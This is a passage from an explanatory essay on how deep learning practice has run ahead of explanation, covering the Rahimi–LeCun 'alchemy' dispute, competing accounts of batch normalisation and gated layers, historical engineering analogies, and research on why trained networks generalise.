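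Coverage is the share of the network's behaviour that the account applies to. The account of line breaks covers a tiny part of what Haiku can do, whereas "it predicts the next token" covers all its output but explains almost none of it. Researchers should also report the behaviours they tried and failed to explain. Lindsay makes a similar point about neuroscience, where people may overrate a method because they never hear about the datasets where it found nothing.

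Brevity matters because a complete list of the weights, with instructions for using them, would meet every other criterion perfectly. Lindsay thinks we should at least be able to find a description more compressed than a list of all the network's weights and activity. Beyond that, a shorter account usually loses some accuracy, and whoever proposes it should state how much. For example, a teacher who offers the rule "I before E" should add that it is wrong about a fifth of the time.

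## Has practice run ahead of explanation, and is that normal?

Machine learning engineers often adopt a technique because it improves results and look for an explanation later, if at all. In a December 2017 award speech at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main conference, Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had "become alchemy". Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that the remark drew a public reply from Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, who thought the habit was normal.

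### The alchemy dispute

In passages quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi credited alchemists with metallurgy, textile dyes and modern glass-making, but added that they also believed they could turn base metals into gold and cure diseases with leeches. He thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service, but objected to it in systems that "govern health care and our participation in civil debate".

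In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineering artefacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He argued that theorists like simple phenomena and study complex ones only when they have practical importance. He also thought that insisting on theory had already done harm. Neural networks often worked, but researchers dropped them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs because nothing guaranteed that training would converge. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

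This is a good argument against using only methods that have a theory, but Rahimi and Recht hadn't proposed that. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post that otherwise praises LeCun's reply, makes the same complaint. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that by rigour he and Rahimi mainly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted the field to keep inventing, but to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, instead of trying things until something beat a benchmark.

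In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi described the problem as one of teaching. LeCun had probably run more experiments than almost anyone and had developed an intuition for what works. Newcomers hear only about entire models and have no small, well-understood pieces to learn from. Rahimi asked people with LeCun's skill to supply those pieces as "simple experiments, simple theorems". Simple cases help theorists too. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* points out that starting where the light is makes sense for someone who wants to understand the terrain and not just find the keys.

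The addendum also contains a correction that supports its own argument. The talk had presented a failed training run as a sign that gradient descent is fragile. The run had failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague found that the rounding had changed one setting of the optimiser, Adam, from 0.999 to 1. Adam keeps a running average of squared slopes, and this setting is the weight on the old average. At 1, new slopes get no weight and the software divides by zero. Recht accepted that this was an ordinary bug, but kept two other examples in which adding up numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a very different result.

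Recht also argued that practitioners adjust a model's design until gradient descent can train it, so a faster optimiser may do worse on that design. Part of gradient descent's apparent success may therefore come from people discarding the models it couldn't train.

### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

The talk's best-known example of a technique that nobody understood was batch normalisation. Recht later wrote that Rahimi had panicked on stage and left out a sentence saying how well it works.

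Batch norm rescales each internal value of a network using that value's mean and standard deviation, a measure of spread, across all the examples in a mini-batch. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the value is 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 for eight images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 1 and 2. If an update to earlier layers doubled every original value and added 3, the normalised values would stay the same. The network then multiplies each normalised value by a trainable number, γ, and adds another, β, so training can restore the original scale if that helps.

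Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalization to reduce what they called internal covariate shift, the change during training in the distribution of a layer's inputs. Suppose the model y = abx has b as its first layer and a as its second, and should output 6 when x is 2. If b is 2, the second layer receives 4, so a must be 1.5. If an update raises b to 3, the second layer receives 6, so a must be 1. Each layer has to keep adjusting to changes in the layers before it, and Ioffe and Szegedy argued that steadier inputs would let it learn faster.

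They added that shifting inputs can stall training altogether. Some networks use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has a slope of 0.25 at x = 0 but less than 0.007 at x = 5. If an update pushes a sigmoid layer's inputs far from zero, almost no gradient reaches earlier layers.

On ImageNet, a network with batch norm matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in a fourteenth of the training steps. This showed that batch norm helped, but not that it helped for the reason Ioffe and Szegedy suggested. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the change in distributions. Others nevertheless repeated the suggestion as fact. As early as 2015, Noh, Hong and Han called it "well known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. Steinhardt admitted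 that he had also disguised speculation as explanation in a 2017 paper.

Engineers could use batch norm without a correct explanation, but it sometimes surprised them. Irpan (2017) had two versions of a network with the same data, loss, optimiser and settings, and one was consistently 2 percentage points less accurate. He was training on two datasets, and he traced the difference to batch norm, which makes the output for one image depend on which other images share its mini-batch.

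### Putting the problem back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran the kind of simple experiment Rahimi had asked for. If batch norm helps by keeping each layer's inputs steady, making the inputs unsteady again should remove the benefit.

They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs: one without batch norm, one with it, and one with batch norm followed by random noise whose mean and spread changed at every training step. The third network's layers received less stable inputs than those of the network without batch norm. It still trained almost as well as the version with ordinary batch norm, and much better than the version without. When they added the same noise to the network without batch norm, it couldn't train at all.

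This is strong evidence that a layer doesn't need steady inputs to learn quickly. A defender of the original explanation could reply that each batch norm layer removes much of the disturbance that the previous layer's noise introduced, so batch norm may still help by stopping disturbances from building up. But this differs from the explanation in the 2015 paper.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition closer to the idea of a moving target. They computed one layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the gradient again. The difference measures how much the updates changed that layer's task. In y = abx with a = 1 and b = 2, the slope for a is −16. A step of size 0.01 moves b to 2.08 and changes the slope for a to about −15.3, a shift of about 0.7.

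By this measure, batch norm often increased the shift. The clearest case was a 25-layer network with no activation functions, trained on all its data at once to avoid noise from mini-batches. The network had almost no shift until batch norm was added. A layer's gradients before and after the updates then became nearly unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

Their own explanation is that batch norm makes the loss smoother, meaning that the gradient changes less as the parameters move. In the one-parameter example, how fast the slope changes determines the largest usable step, and a smoother loss should likewise allow larger steps in a deep network. The researchers moved along the gradient and measured how much it changed. Early in training, the amount of change differed by a factor of nearly 100 between the networks with and without batch norm.

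A theorem accounts for part of this. Adding the same amount to a value for every image, or stretching the values away from their mean, makes no difference after normalisation. Batch norm therefore removes any part of the gradient that points in those directions. For a mini-batch of m images, let g be the list of slopes for the value in each image, let ŷ be the normalised values, and let σ be their original standard deviation. The squared length of the new gradient is then at most

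(γ²/σ²) × [ |g|² − (sum of g)²/m − (g · ŷ)²/m ]

where g · ŷ means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. For four images with normalised values −1, −1, 1 and 1 and slopes 3, 1, 2 and 0, the bracket is 14 − 9 − 1 = 4, where the original gradient had 14. However, if σ is much smaller than γ, the factor in front can make the gradient larger instead. The theorem also describes one layer at one moment, so it doesn't prove that a whole training run will go faster.

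Experiments with other ways of normalising gave better evidence that batch norm helps by smoothing the loss rather than by keeping each layer's inputs steady. The researchers replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, and the inputs then shifted more than in a network with no normalisation. These versions still smoothed the loss and trained about as well as batch norm.

### What researchers think now

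The smoothing account has gained support, but the question is still open. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats the two accounts as complementary but considers smoothing easier to test directly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches that batch norm resolves internal covariate shift. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) rejects a smaller claim by Santurkar and colleagues, that batch norm gives training a better starting point.

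*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests another explanation, that batch norm helps by separating the length of a list of weights from its direction. Doubling all the weights that feed a value doubles that value for every image. Normalisation cancels the doubling, so those weights control only the direction and γ controls the scale. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another account for networks with shortcuts that let values skip layers, in which batch norm makes the network behave at first as if it had fewer layers. Researchers got similar results without batch norm by changing the starting parameters or adding one trainable number to each block.

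These explanations could all be partly right, since a network that starts out effectively shallow may also have a smoother loss. Meanwhile, engineers largely replaced batch norm in language models before anyone agreed on why it worked. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), modern architectures increasingly use methods such as RMSNorm, which divides a list of values by its typical size without subtracting the mean or using the other examples in the mini-batch.

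### Success without an explanation

Noam Shazeer of Google handled the lack of an explanation differently. An ordinary feedforward layer in a transformer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies an activation function (such as one that replaces negative values with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A gated layer multiplies the input by two matrices separately, applies the activation function to one result, and multiplies the two results entry by entry before the final matrix. If an entry is 6 in the activated result and 0.5 in the other, the gated layer passes on 3, while the ordinary layer would pass on 6.

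*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared several gated layers with ordinary ones, making the gated layers narrower so that every model had the same number of parameters. After 524,288 training steps, the loss on held-out text was 1.677 with the ordinary layer and 1.633 with the best gated one. In shorter runs, repeated four times, the gap was 0.055 and the results varied by about 0.005. Even a gated layer with no activation function beat the ordinary layer, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the gate's multiplication.

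*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Noam Shazeer, 2020) offers no explanation for why its gated layers work and concludes, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." The joke was at least honest about the lack of an explanation. Nobody had to unlearn a wrong one afterwards, as they did with batch norm, and the result was easy to check. When *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested the idea, one gated layer reduced the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807, while changing only the activation function to GELU reduced it only to 1.863.

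Gated layers are now standard in openly released language models, but Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) still describe the reasons for the layers' advantage as unclear. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* offers a partial explanation for very wide two-layer networks, under assumptions that make training behave much like fitting a linear model. The error then shrinks faster in some directions than in others, and the condition number, κ, is the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest. In the worst case, each step multiplies the loss by 1 − 1/κ. At that rate, reducing the loss a hundredfold takes about 458 steps if κ is 100 and 44 if κ is 10.

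Lyu and colleagues show that gating reduces κ for random inputs. With gating, the network treats unrelated examples as less alike, so learning one disturbs the others less. They also found that gated models trained faster but had about the same gap between performance on training data and on new data. The result fits Shazeer's findings, but language models have many layers and their inputs aren't random, so this may not be the main reason gating helps them.

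### Does theory usually come later?

LeCun's list of inventions is right about the theories he names. Each invention also relied on earlier knowledge, which he doesn't mention.

| Invention | Theory that came later | Knowledge that came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Kepler's account of how its lenses form an image, 1611 | the geometry of light rays, studied since antiquity |
| Newcomen's steam engine, 1712 | thermodynamics, from Carnot in 1824 to Clausius and Kelvin around 1850 | air pressure, from experiments in the 1640s and 1650s |
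| Aeroplane, 1903 | Prandtl's theory of wings, 1918 | Lilienthal's measurements of lift, 1889 |
| Radio, 1890s | information theory, 1948 | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, 1860s |
| Electronic computer, 1940s | computer science as a discipline, from the 1950s | Turing's theory of computation, 1936 |

Radio is a poor example for LeCun. Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the laboratory in the 1880s to test the theory, before anyone sent a message with them.

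The steam engine is a much better example of practice running ahead of explanation. Newcomen's engine condensed steam inside a cylinder to leave a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Its builders needed to know that air exerts pressure, but they had no theory of how much work a given amount of heat could do. Engineers improved the engine anyway. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small test engine, varied its features one at a time and recorded the results. The full-sized engines he then designed used markedly less coal. His method was closer to what Rahimi wanted than to trying things until they work.

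The Wright brothers also relied on careful measurement. They calculated the lift of a wing, in pounds, as

lift = k × area × speed² × lift coefficient

where the lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is the same for all wings. For k they used 0.005, a figure that engineers had taken from a table Smeaton published in 1759. A wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with a lift coefficient of 0.5, should then lift 300 pounds. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wing shapes. They concluded that k was about 0.0033, which reduces the 300 pounds to 198, and that long, narrow wings did better than the ones they had been using. They flew a powered aeroplane two years later.

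Engineers had repeated the wrong value of k for more than a century, much as researchers repeated the covariate shift explanation. Direct tests corrected both errors. Theory was not always better than measurement, either. A formula derived from Newton's mechanics made lift proportional to the square of the sine of the wing's angle, which gives far too little lift at the small angles aeroplanes use.

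Theory came before practice in nuclear energy. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one. The discovery of fission in 1938 was an experimental surprise, but Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, after years of calculation and measurement.

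The theory also made the reactor safer to start. A chain reaction dies out when each fission leads on average to fewer than one further fission, and grows when it leads to more than one. The team let this average rise to about 1.0006. If every neutron had caused the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, as most do, the reaction would have grown about 1.8 times larger every second. But physicists already knew that less than 1% of neutrons emerge seconds later. The team kept the average so close to 1 that the reaction couldn't grow without these late neutrons, so it grew over minutes, slowly enough for people to stop it.

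Theory doesn't guarantee safety. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. Still, Fermi's team knew beforehand which quantity would make their reactor dangerous and how to keep it within limits, while Newcomen's successors lacked that knowledge about their boilers.

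LeCun is right that useful machines often come before the theory that best explains them, but his examples don't show that the machines came before any relevant science. The most successful inventors who worked without a theory did a great deal of controlled measurement, so their record supports Rahimi as much as LeCun.

### Is it engineering?

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, is harsher in his book *Better without AI* (2023). He argues that current AI practice isn't even engineering, because it lacks the scientific understanding that engineering rests on. He thinks holding the field to engineering norms would make its systems considerably safer.

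Yann LeCun called deep learning an "engineering science", like the telescope or the steam engine. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, objected in VentureBeat in 2023 that earlier engineering "was built atop natural science", so people understood the mechanisms involved. He argued that the basic theory of water applies to a dam of any size, whereas builders of language models have made them too big to investigate scientifically.

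The steam engine is a counterexample to Gilbert's history, because its builders did not understand how heat becomes work. The best reply to both critics is that engineers need to know how something will behave within stated limits, and they can learn this from measurement as well as theory. The Wrights could design a wing from their tables without knowing why air flowed around it as it did. Deep learning has some knowledge of this kind. For instance, developers can often forecast a large model's final loss from smaller training runs, and they have reliable recipes for setting the step size.

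But the reply applies much better to training than to the finished model. A table of lift coefficients specifies the shapes and angles it applies to, but developers have no comparable table of the requests a chatbot will handle badly, and testing it on one set of requests may reveal little about how it handles another. Chapman has a point here, although better measurement could supply the missing knowledge without a deep theory.

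### What happened while people waited

In LeCun's history, theory eventually followed each invention. That fits the claim that theory usually comes later, but it doesn't show that waiting for theory is safe. Whether it is safe depends on what goes wrong in the meantime, how soon people notice, and whether they can recover.

Many people died in steam boiler explosions before engineers could explain them. In the nineteenth century engineers turned to high-pressure steam, which made engines small and powerful enough for boats and trains, and boilers began to explode. In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions since 1816 had killed 2,562 people. One of the many explanations proposed was that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited.

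In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran federally funded experiments on boilers. Its committee found no support for the hydrogen theory, and showed that an ordinary build-up of pressure could burst a boiler. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852 that required pressure tests and licensed engineers. Deaths from explosions then fell, but in 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed well over a thousand people.

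Experiments, inspection and enforceable rules made boilers safer. Thermodynamics, which was taking shape in the same years, contributed little. It sets a limit on how much work an engine can get from heat, but an inspector can't use it to check whether a riveted plate will hold. People therefore didn't have to wait for a full theory, but they did have to deliberately investigate the causes of explosions, and they put this off for decades after the danger was obvious.

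Boiler failures were also easy to learn from in some ways, because an explosion was impossible to miss and left plenty of people alive to investigate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that failures of advanced AI would be as easy to learn from. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science", and *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports their claim that AI companies are building software they don't understand. In the book's online material, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares AI with early submarines, which often flooded or exploded while engineers learned to build them. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't safely learn to align AI more capable than themselves through this kind of trial and error, because a single failure could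 leave no one alive to try again.

This is a much more serious charge than Rahimi's. He worried about unreliable systems in hospitals and public debate, and thought better experiments would help. Yudkowsky and Soares think the field is too immature for its builders to continue at all. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. This is a fair objection to the comparison with alchemy, which can't be used to predict how an AI system will fail. It applies equally to anyone who cites the steam engine to show that AI will turn out well.

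People inside the field have also used the word "alchemy" with less alarm. In a 2023 talk that VentureBeat quotes, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, described training a network as "maybe alchemy" and said that people build "a process which builds the thing" rather than the model itself. *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing*, an essay on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, calls AI's progress without a theory impressive and says that AI, unlike alchemy, is useful.

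By 2026 researchers were making similar admissions in technical papers, in plainer terms. DeepSeek's engineers did not claim to know why their remedies for loss spikes worked, and Lyu and colleagues called the reasons for a layer that most open language models already used "unclear". Such statements are easier to act on than a charge of alchemy because each identifies a technique that somebody can test.

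## Why do trained networks succeed on data they have not seen?

Generalisation, meaning good performance on data not used in training, is much more important than batch norm, and engineers have also relied on it for years without an agreed explanation. A network with a million parameters can fit 50,000 labelled images in a vast number of ways, many of which would be useless on new images. Gradient descent usually finds one that works on new images too. Researchers disagree about how much this is due to gradient descent and how much to the network and the data.

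### Why statisticians expected large networks to memorise

Fitting past data is impressive only if the model was chosen from few possible rules. If a rule chosen in advance gets 20 yes-or-no answers right, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a coin would do this about once in a million tries. But if someone searches through a million arbitrary rules after seeing the answers, at least one will probably fit by luck, and it will do no better than a coin on the next question.

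Statistical learning theory makes this idea precise with capacity, a measure of how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. One version, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the capacity is small compared with the number of examples, the training error of every model in the class is probably close to its error on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that capacity can differ from the number of parameters. The family of curves sin(αx), for example, has one parameter but infinite capacity. In neural networks, however, capacity grows with the number of weights.

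Practitioners therefore looked for a model large enough to capture the real patterns but too small to fit the noise. They also used regularisation, such as weight decay, which trades some fit for a simpler model. They saw a perfect fit to the training data as a warning sign of overfitting.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones, so a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on these labels without changing the settings. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, so one might expect training to stall.

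| Network | Parameters | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| plain network, one layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Guessing among ten classes gives a test error of 90%. The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a few times longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

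The same network, trained in the same way, can therefore generalise well or not at all. An explanation based only on the network's size or the training procedure can't account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues used this to dismiss three standard explanations. The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity (which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels) are both so large for these networks that they guarantee nothing about performance on new data. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the learned model, doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same whether the labels are real or random.

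Regularisation was not the main reason either. Inception generalised well without weight decay or randomly cropped images, and adding both reduced its test error on the true labels from 14.3% to about 11%.

The experiment left researchers without an explanation for why the networks they used in practice generalised. It did not contradict the classical theorems, which give conditions that guarantee good generalisation, because a model can generalise without meeting them.

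### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows towards the size at which it can just fit its training data, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as in the standard textbook account. As the model grows beyond that size, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

A model that estimates the temperature from faulty thermometers shows how this can happen. It multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. It is trained on two days, when the true temperatures were 10 and 20 degrees, and tested on another, when the true temperature was 15.

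| Thermometer | First training day (10°) | Second training day (20°) | Test day (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 19 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| C | 9 | 21 | 16 |
| D | 8 | 20 | 13 |

Gradient descent, starting with every weight at zero, gives these results:

| Thermometers used | Learned weights | Fits the training days? | Test prediction | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | no | 0 | 15 |
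| A | 1.02 | roughly | 16.3 | 1.3 |
| A and B | 5 and −3.75 | exactly | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.24, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.24 | exactly | 14.7 | 0.3 |

With two thermometers, only one pair of weights fits both training days exactly. To cancel the thermometers' errors on those two days, the weights have to be large and of opposite signs, so they magnify the errors on any other day. With four thermometers, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly. Gradient descent finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. Here that set is close to a plain average, in which the errors partly cancel.

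The readings are contrived to make the effect obvious, but large networks behave similarly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows the same fall, rise and fall in the test loss of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, as its layers get wider.

### Two explanations

The first explanation is that gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions. In the thermometer model, adding 1, −1, 1 and −1 to the four weights leaves the predictions for the training days unchanged but moves the test prediction from 14.7 to 19.7. Gradient descent avoids that solution because every update is a combination of the readings from the two training days, and no such combination can move the weights in that direction. If it had started at 1, −1, 1 and −1 instead of zero, it would have ended at the bad solution. The preference for small weights therefore depends on both the update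 rule and the starting point. For deep networks, researchers have proved related preferences only in special cases.

The second explanation is that generalisation comes from the network and the data. Perhaps most parameter settings that fit the training data also generalise, so any method of finding one would work. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis.

This explanation relies on many settings of a network computing the same function. Suppose each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, and a simple function leaves one unit unused. If the unit's outgoing weight is zero, its ten incoming weights can take any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations without affecting the output. A complicated function that needs every unit doesn't allow this. Choosing weights at random would therefore produce simple functions far more often. The thermometer model has no spare units, and each set of weights gives a different function,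 so this can't explain its success.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need networks that fit the training data but that gradient descent did not find.

### Finding networks without gradients

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this idea directly. They first confirmed that bad solutions exist by using gradient descent with a "poisoned" loss on a toy problem to find small networks that fitted 11 training examples but failed on five test examples. Ordinary training found no such networks. They then tried "guess and check", drawing parameters uniformly at random until a network classified every training example correctly. With few training examples, the networks found this way were about as accurate on new data as those from gradient descent.

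Nobody can run this test at a realistic scale. Random guessing would get 32 yes-or-no labels all right about once in 4.3 billion tries, and 600 ten-way labels all right once in 10⁶⁰⁰. A network's bias toward simple functions improves these odds when the labels have a simple pattern, but the odds still get worse very quickly as the dataset grows.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often gradient descent arrives at a given function with how often random sampling would. They estimated the odds for random sampling instead of drawing random samples, which let them use larger training sets. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks with gradient descent, stopping each one when it first classified all its training data correctly. They counted two networks as having learned the same function if they gave the same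 labels to a test set.

The two probabilities were closely correlated across several kinds of network, several versions of gradient descent, and tasks that included handwritten digits and film reviews. Under random sampling, the probabilities of functions that fit the training data could differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the likely functions had low error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the network's structure is the main reason it generalises, and that the choice of optimiser has a "second order" effect.

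However, the random side of the comparison used Gaussian processes instead of a sample of real networks. These statistical models match infinitely wide networks but only approximate finite ones. The tasks also had only two classes. A second-order effect could still matter a great deal to an engineer who has worked for months to reduce an error rate by one percentage point.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison with up to 32 training examples and reached a different conclusion. Wider networks generalised better only when trained by gradient descent, so the benefit came from gradient descent. Extra depth hurt generalisation about equally under gradient descent and guessing, so that effect came from the architecture. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier, more favourable result for guessing to how Chiang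 and colleagues scaled the starting weights and the loss.

Guess and check works only with the right kind of architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that it stops producing good networks when applied to an "unbiased learner", an architecture specially built without the usual bias toward simple functions.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent is sometimes necessary for generalisation. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a model multiplies several matrices together, much as y = abx multiplies two numbers. The model must recover a matrix with a simple structure (low rank) from too few measurements to determine it. Guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the data, gets worse as the matrices get wider. Eventually, weights that fit the data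 do no better on unseen data than weights chosen without it. This happens because random weights in a very wide model make the entries of the product almost independent, so getting some right gives almost no information about the others.

Increasing depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, the simplest structure. Alexander and colleagues proved that in the linear case, guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as depth increases. Gradient descent did well in both their wide and deep models. The results are exact, but matrix factorisation is much simpler than an image classifier.

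In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. To estimate what random sampling would find, they used a method from physics. A program moves between networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and the more often it has visited a level of accuracy, the less likely it is to return there. How strongly it has to avoid each level indicates how common networks with that accuracy are. The longest runs took more than three weeks.

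The table gives their results for the smallest network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Test accuracy, random sampling | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
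| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

A random network that fits 600 digits classifies three-quarters of new ones correctly, where chance is 10%, so a network can generalise substantially without gradient descent. Gradient descent's advantage in percentage points also shrinks as the data grows. Pakman and colleagues take this to reconcile the earlier results, but an accuracy gap tends to shrink anyway as both methods improve. Gradient descent's advantage measured by the ratio of errors shrinks on Fashion-MNIST but grows on MNIST. Six hundred images is also a tiny dataset, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at realistic sizes.

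A proof from October 2026 covers networks with ordinary continuous weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider choosing uniformly at random among all the settings, within a fixed range, that fit the data. If a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, they show that a random network of width W and depth D will probably have an error of at most about

w × d × W × D / n

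where n is the number of examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Suppose a network of width 10 and depth 3 would be enough, and someone uses one of width 1,000 and depth 10. The product is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million parameters. The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on how simple the data is, even though the selection rule has no preference for simplicity.

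The proof extends to data with some wrong labels, but when a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, the bound is roughly that fraction times the network's width, W. At a width of 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand makes the bound useless. The bound also gets worse as the network gets wider, so it can't explain why wider networks often do better.

Together, these results suggest that the structure of networks accounts for much of their generalisation, and that gradient descent often improves it substantially. Different optimisers seem to help by similar amounts. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training one image classifier with each of 13 methods, two of which used no gradients, and every version generalised far better than a linear model. Gradient descent is still indispensable in practice, because nobody could guess the weights that make a large network fit its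 data.

### Wilson's case that there is no mystery

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University thinks researchers have exaggerated the puzzle. He argues that double descent and harmless perfect fits to the training data also occur in much simpler models, and that theory from before the deep learning boom can explain them. Physicists had described double descent by 1989, and Belkin's paper also shows it in random forests, which are not neural networks.

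Wilson's central idea is the soft inductive bias, which means that a model can allow complicated solutions but favour simple ones. For example, a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ can fit almost anything. Suppose training minimises its error plus a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each power of x, so that a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 512 times as heavily as the same coefficient on x. Given points near a straight line, the model learns something close to a line, but given pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits the noise exactly. The networks in the random-label experiment also fitted noise exactly. Wilson repeated the noisy-label version of that experiment with a Gaussian process, which fitted every wrong label in CIFAR-10 and still generalised reasonably well.

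His formal argument uses a bound that depends on the learned model and not on everything the network could have learned. Before seeing the data, someone gives each possible model a weight P, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If simpler models get more weight, with P = 2⁻ᵇ for a model whose shortest description takes b bits, then ln(1/P) is about 0.69b. A model that compresses to a small file therefore has a strong guarantee, no matter how large the original network was.

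The Inception network's 1.65 million parameters, at 32 bits each, take up about 53 million bits. With 50,000 examples and no training errors, the bound is then about 1,900%, which is worthless. If the network could be compressed to 500 bytes, the bound would be about 17%. Compression can't help this much with random labels, because any description of a network that has memorised 50,000 random ten-way labels must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them, which keeps the bound above 100%. Unlike the VC dimension, the bound can therefore differ between the real and random labels in Zhang's experiment.

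Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who in 2022 used a refined bound of this type to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Later work has given meaningful bounds for language models too. Wilson notes that many language models have fewer parameters than training examples, so the original puzzle applies less directly to them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If training uses each passage only about once, the loss on each new batch already measures performance on unseen text.

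### What the word "simplicity" leaves out

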